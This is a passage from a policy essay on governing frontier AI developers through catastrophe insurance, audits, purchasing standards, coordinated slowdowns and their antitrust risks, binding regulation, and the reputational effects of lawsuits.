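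Insurers are best at making companies more careful when they cover a few large companies against rare disasters that would hurt outsiders. An insurer gives far more attention to a single policy worth more than about $100 million than to the same coverage spread over thousands of small policies. In studies of pollution insurance, coverage for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have made companies more careful, while coverage for small, frequent pollution sometimes made them less careful. Specialist insurers tend to do better than general ones. So do *mutuals*, which belong to the companies they insure, because the owners profit directly from each other's care.

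Insurers can also reduce their payouts without making anyone safer. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who help companies keep damaging findings about their security out of court. Insurers competing for a new market may charge too little and learn about the risk only from later losses. They have also done badly with harms that appear decades later, such as asbestos poisoning, because by then the careless company may have closed. Insurers also struggle with crime, since criminals change their methods in response to new defenses. This matters for AI because misuse is one of its main dangers.

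### Insuring AI disasters

Existing policies probably cover most of the small accidents that AI causes now, but they almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Nolan reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might be more than any one insurer, and possibly the whole industry, could cover. That is plausible, because American insurers have about $1.1 trillion in spare capital to cover all property damage and accidents, not just those caused by AI.

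*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends that governments require insurance only for the few developers at the frontier, and only against specified catastrophes. Each policy would cover at least $2 billion, and a developer could not use its own subsidiary as the insurer. Because insurers probably wouldn't offer this much voluntarily, the government would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make existing insurers provide the coverage jointly if the developers didn't. A looser requirement, covering many companies for about $100 million each, would achieve little because insurers would compete on price and exclude the worst risks.

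A large developer could afford the insurance. Even if the insurer charged 10% of the coverage each year, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The developer would also get inspectors with a financial reason to look for dangers that customers don't notice.

But an insurer that covers the first $2 billion of a $2 trillion disaster bears only a thousandth of the loss, the same share as the developer in the earlier example. It has good reason to prevent disasters in general but no extra reason to prevent the largest ones, so insurance works best where the precautions that prevent smaller disasters also prevent the largest. The proposal also relies on insurers being able to price a risk with no history. They have priced nuclear accidents successfully, but the September 11 attacks surprised them, and many then stopped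 covering terrorism.

The nuclear industry is the main precedent, but a mixed one. American Nuclear Insurers already covered the Three Mile Island plant before its 1979 accident. Afterwards, nuclear plant owners set up an inspection body and a mutual insurer, and eventually let the inspections affect premiums. The inspectors relied mostly on peer pressure, but they once forced out a plant owner's top executives by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. Their influence depended partly on that regulator's power to revoke licenses.

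### Audits, purchasing rules and investors' checks

*AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) makes a broader case for private incentives. It recommends insurance, independent audits, purchasing standards and *due diligence*, the checks investors make before putting in money. All four need reliable information, so the paper also calls for developers to publish facts about their models in a standard form.

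Their reasoning starts from the fear of loss. They measure what an AI investment is worth to a company as

E(X) − λσ(X)

where E(X) is the expected profit, σ(X) is how much that profit might vary, and λ is how much the company dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a bank expects to gain $10 million from using a model, give or take $4 million, and its λ is 0.5. The model is worth $8 million to the bank. An audit that halved the uncertainty would raise this to $9 million, so the bank would pay up to $1 million for the audit. That could support a large market in safety checks.

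This calculation leaves out harm to strangers unless somebody makes the bank pay for it. Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that expected profit does not normally account for such harm, and they deny that market forces alone can adequately protect society. They present their four methods as an addition to regulation.

Their examples also tend to involve governments or self-interest. Owners of commercial buildings fitted better roofs to reduce their insurance bills, but the roofs protected their own property. Zoom hired outside auditors and improved its encryption after criticism in 2020, but the Federal Trade Commission accused it that year of misleading users about encryption. In another example, they credit investors with pushing BP towards renewable energy after the Deepwater Horizon spill, but BP sharply cut its planned spending on renewables in 2025.

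Purchasing standards are the most promising of the four, because a large buyer can insist on protections for other people. The American military, with a budget of $916 billion, already requires suppliers to meet security standards. But large buyers can also demand less caution, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

### Why developers might want a common rule

A developer that fears losing customers to a faster rival may welcome a rule that slows them both. Suppose two developers are each considering a two-month delay for safety work. If both delay, each loses $1 billion in postponed sales but avoids $2 billion in expected losses from an accident that would frighten customers away from AI, for a net gain of $1 billion. If only one delays, it loses another $3 billion as customers move to its rival and avoids only $1 billion in expected accident losses. It ends up $3 billion worse off, while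 its rival gains $4 billion. Each developer therefore does better by not delaying, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a rule that made them both delay.

AI developers could try to agree privately, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued all four companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers argue that an agreement to slow down would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

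The subscribers object to what they call substituting "collective restraint for individual accountability", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress, the White House or a government agency for regulation. Neither approach needs a private agreement, but a company acting alone may lose customers, so regulation is the safer way to slow everyone.

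The lawsuit may fail, since public statements of support on the same day don't prove that the companies made an agreement. But if they did, they can't count on safety as a defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Courts have good reason to be suspicious of this argument, because companies could use it to avoid the expense of competing.

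Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem in his essay. He asked the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them, and added that officials would not need to take part, as Huamani reported.

### What Amodei asked for in November

On November 30, Amodei called for binding limits. ABC News reported that he wanted the law to block the training or release of models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security had improved to match. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test commercial models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies.

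These proposals are good evidence that Anthropic doesn't expect competition to permit as much caution as it says is needed. A company that thought customers would reward a long delay would have less reason to ask for a law. The other leaders' support in September for a shared slowdown suggests they see the same problem. But leading companies also have other reasons to want rules, since limits on new models could help them stay ahead. Publicly supporting regulation also improves a company's image and requires little of it until a law passes. A request for rules is most convincing when it would constrain the company making it, and Amodei's proposed limits would apply to Anthropic's most capable models first.

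### Objections to regulation

Regulators usually know less about a technology than the companies they regulate, so they may choose the wrong tests or forbid a useful product because they misjudge its danger. This objection is especially strong for AI, because models change faster than most rules do. Inspectors inside the companies would help. METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, which shows that outsiders can find problems when they have enough access. Regulators would still have to decide how much risk to accept without knowing how large it is. Leaving the decision to developers doesn't avoid that problem, since they don't know either and bear only part of the harm.

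Another danger is *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The FAA let Boeing do some of its own safety checks, and Boeing employees deceived the agency about the 737 MAX. Regulators also have their own reputations to protect. In *A Reputational Theory of Corporate Law*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of his 2015 paper, the legal scholar Roy Shapira argues that American regulators and courts sometimes choose penalties that look tough but do companies little harm. Keeping liability alongside regulation reduces the danger, because victims can sue without a regulator's permission.

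Rules can also protect large companies from new competitors. Moreira Tomei and colleagues note that military purchasing standards already do this, since small suppliers struggle to afford the paperwork. A $200 million insurance bill would be minor for Anthropic but could ruin a start-up. Limiting the strictest rules to the most capable models would spare most small companies, though a start-up trying to reach the frontier would still have to pay to comply. That may be reasonable if its model would be as dangerous as its rivals'.

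The hardest objection to answer is that a national rule doesn't bind foreign developers. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If the US government wants to keep that lead, it can impose only a limited delay unless China accepts one too. A national rule could still require testing and security that take little time, and a country can apply its standards to foreign models sold there. It has much less control over a model that anyone can download.

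### How legal findings affect reputation

Courts and regulators also make reputation more effective, because they can force companies to reveal what customers could not discover themselves. The CLS Blue Sky Blog presents this as the main effect of corporate law, more important than the penalties. In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand the other's internal documents before trial. A case against an AI developer might reveal that managers ignored a failed safety test, even if the developer won.

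In Shapiro's formula, such a case raises *d*, the chance that buyers discover poor quality. If lawsuits and inspections raised *d* from 2% to 10% a year in the earlier example, the premium needed to keep a developer honest would fall from $50 to $10, and more customers would be willing to pay it. The developer would also have more reason to avoid the lawsuit, since it could lose business as well as pay damages.

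Companies know that lawsuits can reveal damaging information, and they often pay to keep it private. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and embarrassing evidence about both began to emerge. Other nuclear companies pressed them to settle, and they did. Shapira's summary argues that American securities regulators have had a similar habit of accepting large payments in quick settlements that reveal little. The regulator gets an impressive fine, but customers and investors learn almost nothing about which companies to trust.

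Strong criticism from a judge doesn't always damage a company's reputation. In a case over executive pay at Disney, the court criticized people who had already left, so the company and its current managers escaped much of the blame. Newspapers also choose which findings to report, and companies try to distract them. A settlement with an AI developer would inform customers better if it included test results and a clear account of who ignored what, even if the fine were smaller.

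Lawsuits can also make developers more secretive. If plaintiffs can use a company's safety research against it, lawyers may advise the company not to write down what it finds, or not to look. Lawmakers can limit this by requiring certain tests and reports, so that a company can't protect itself by staying ignorant. The lawsuits over deaths linked to Character.AI were public enough to warn parents about the company's chatbots. But a developer's failure to guard against biological weapons might not lead to a lawsuit until far too late, and customers would learn of it before then only if a regulator had the power to investigate and published its findings.
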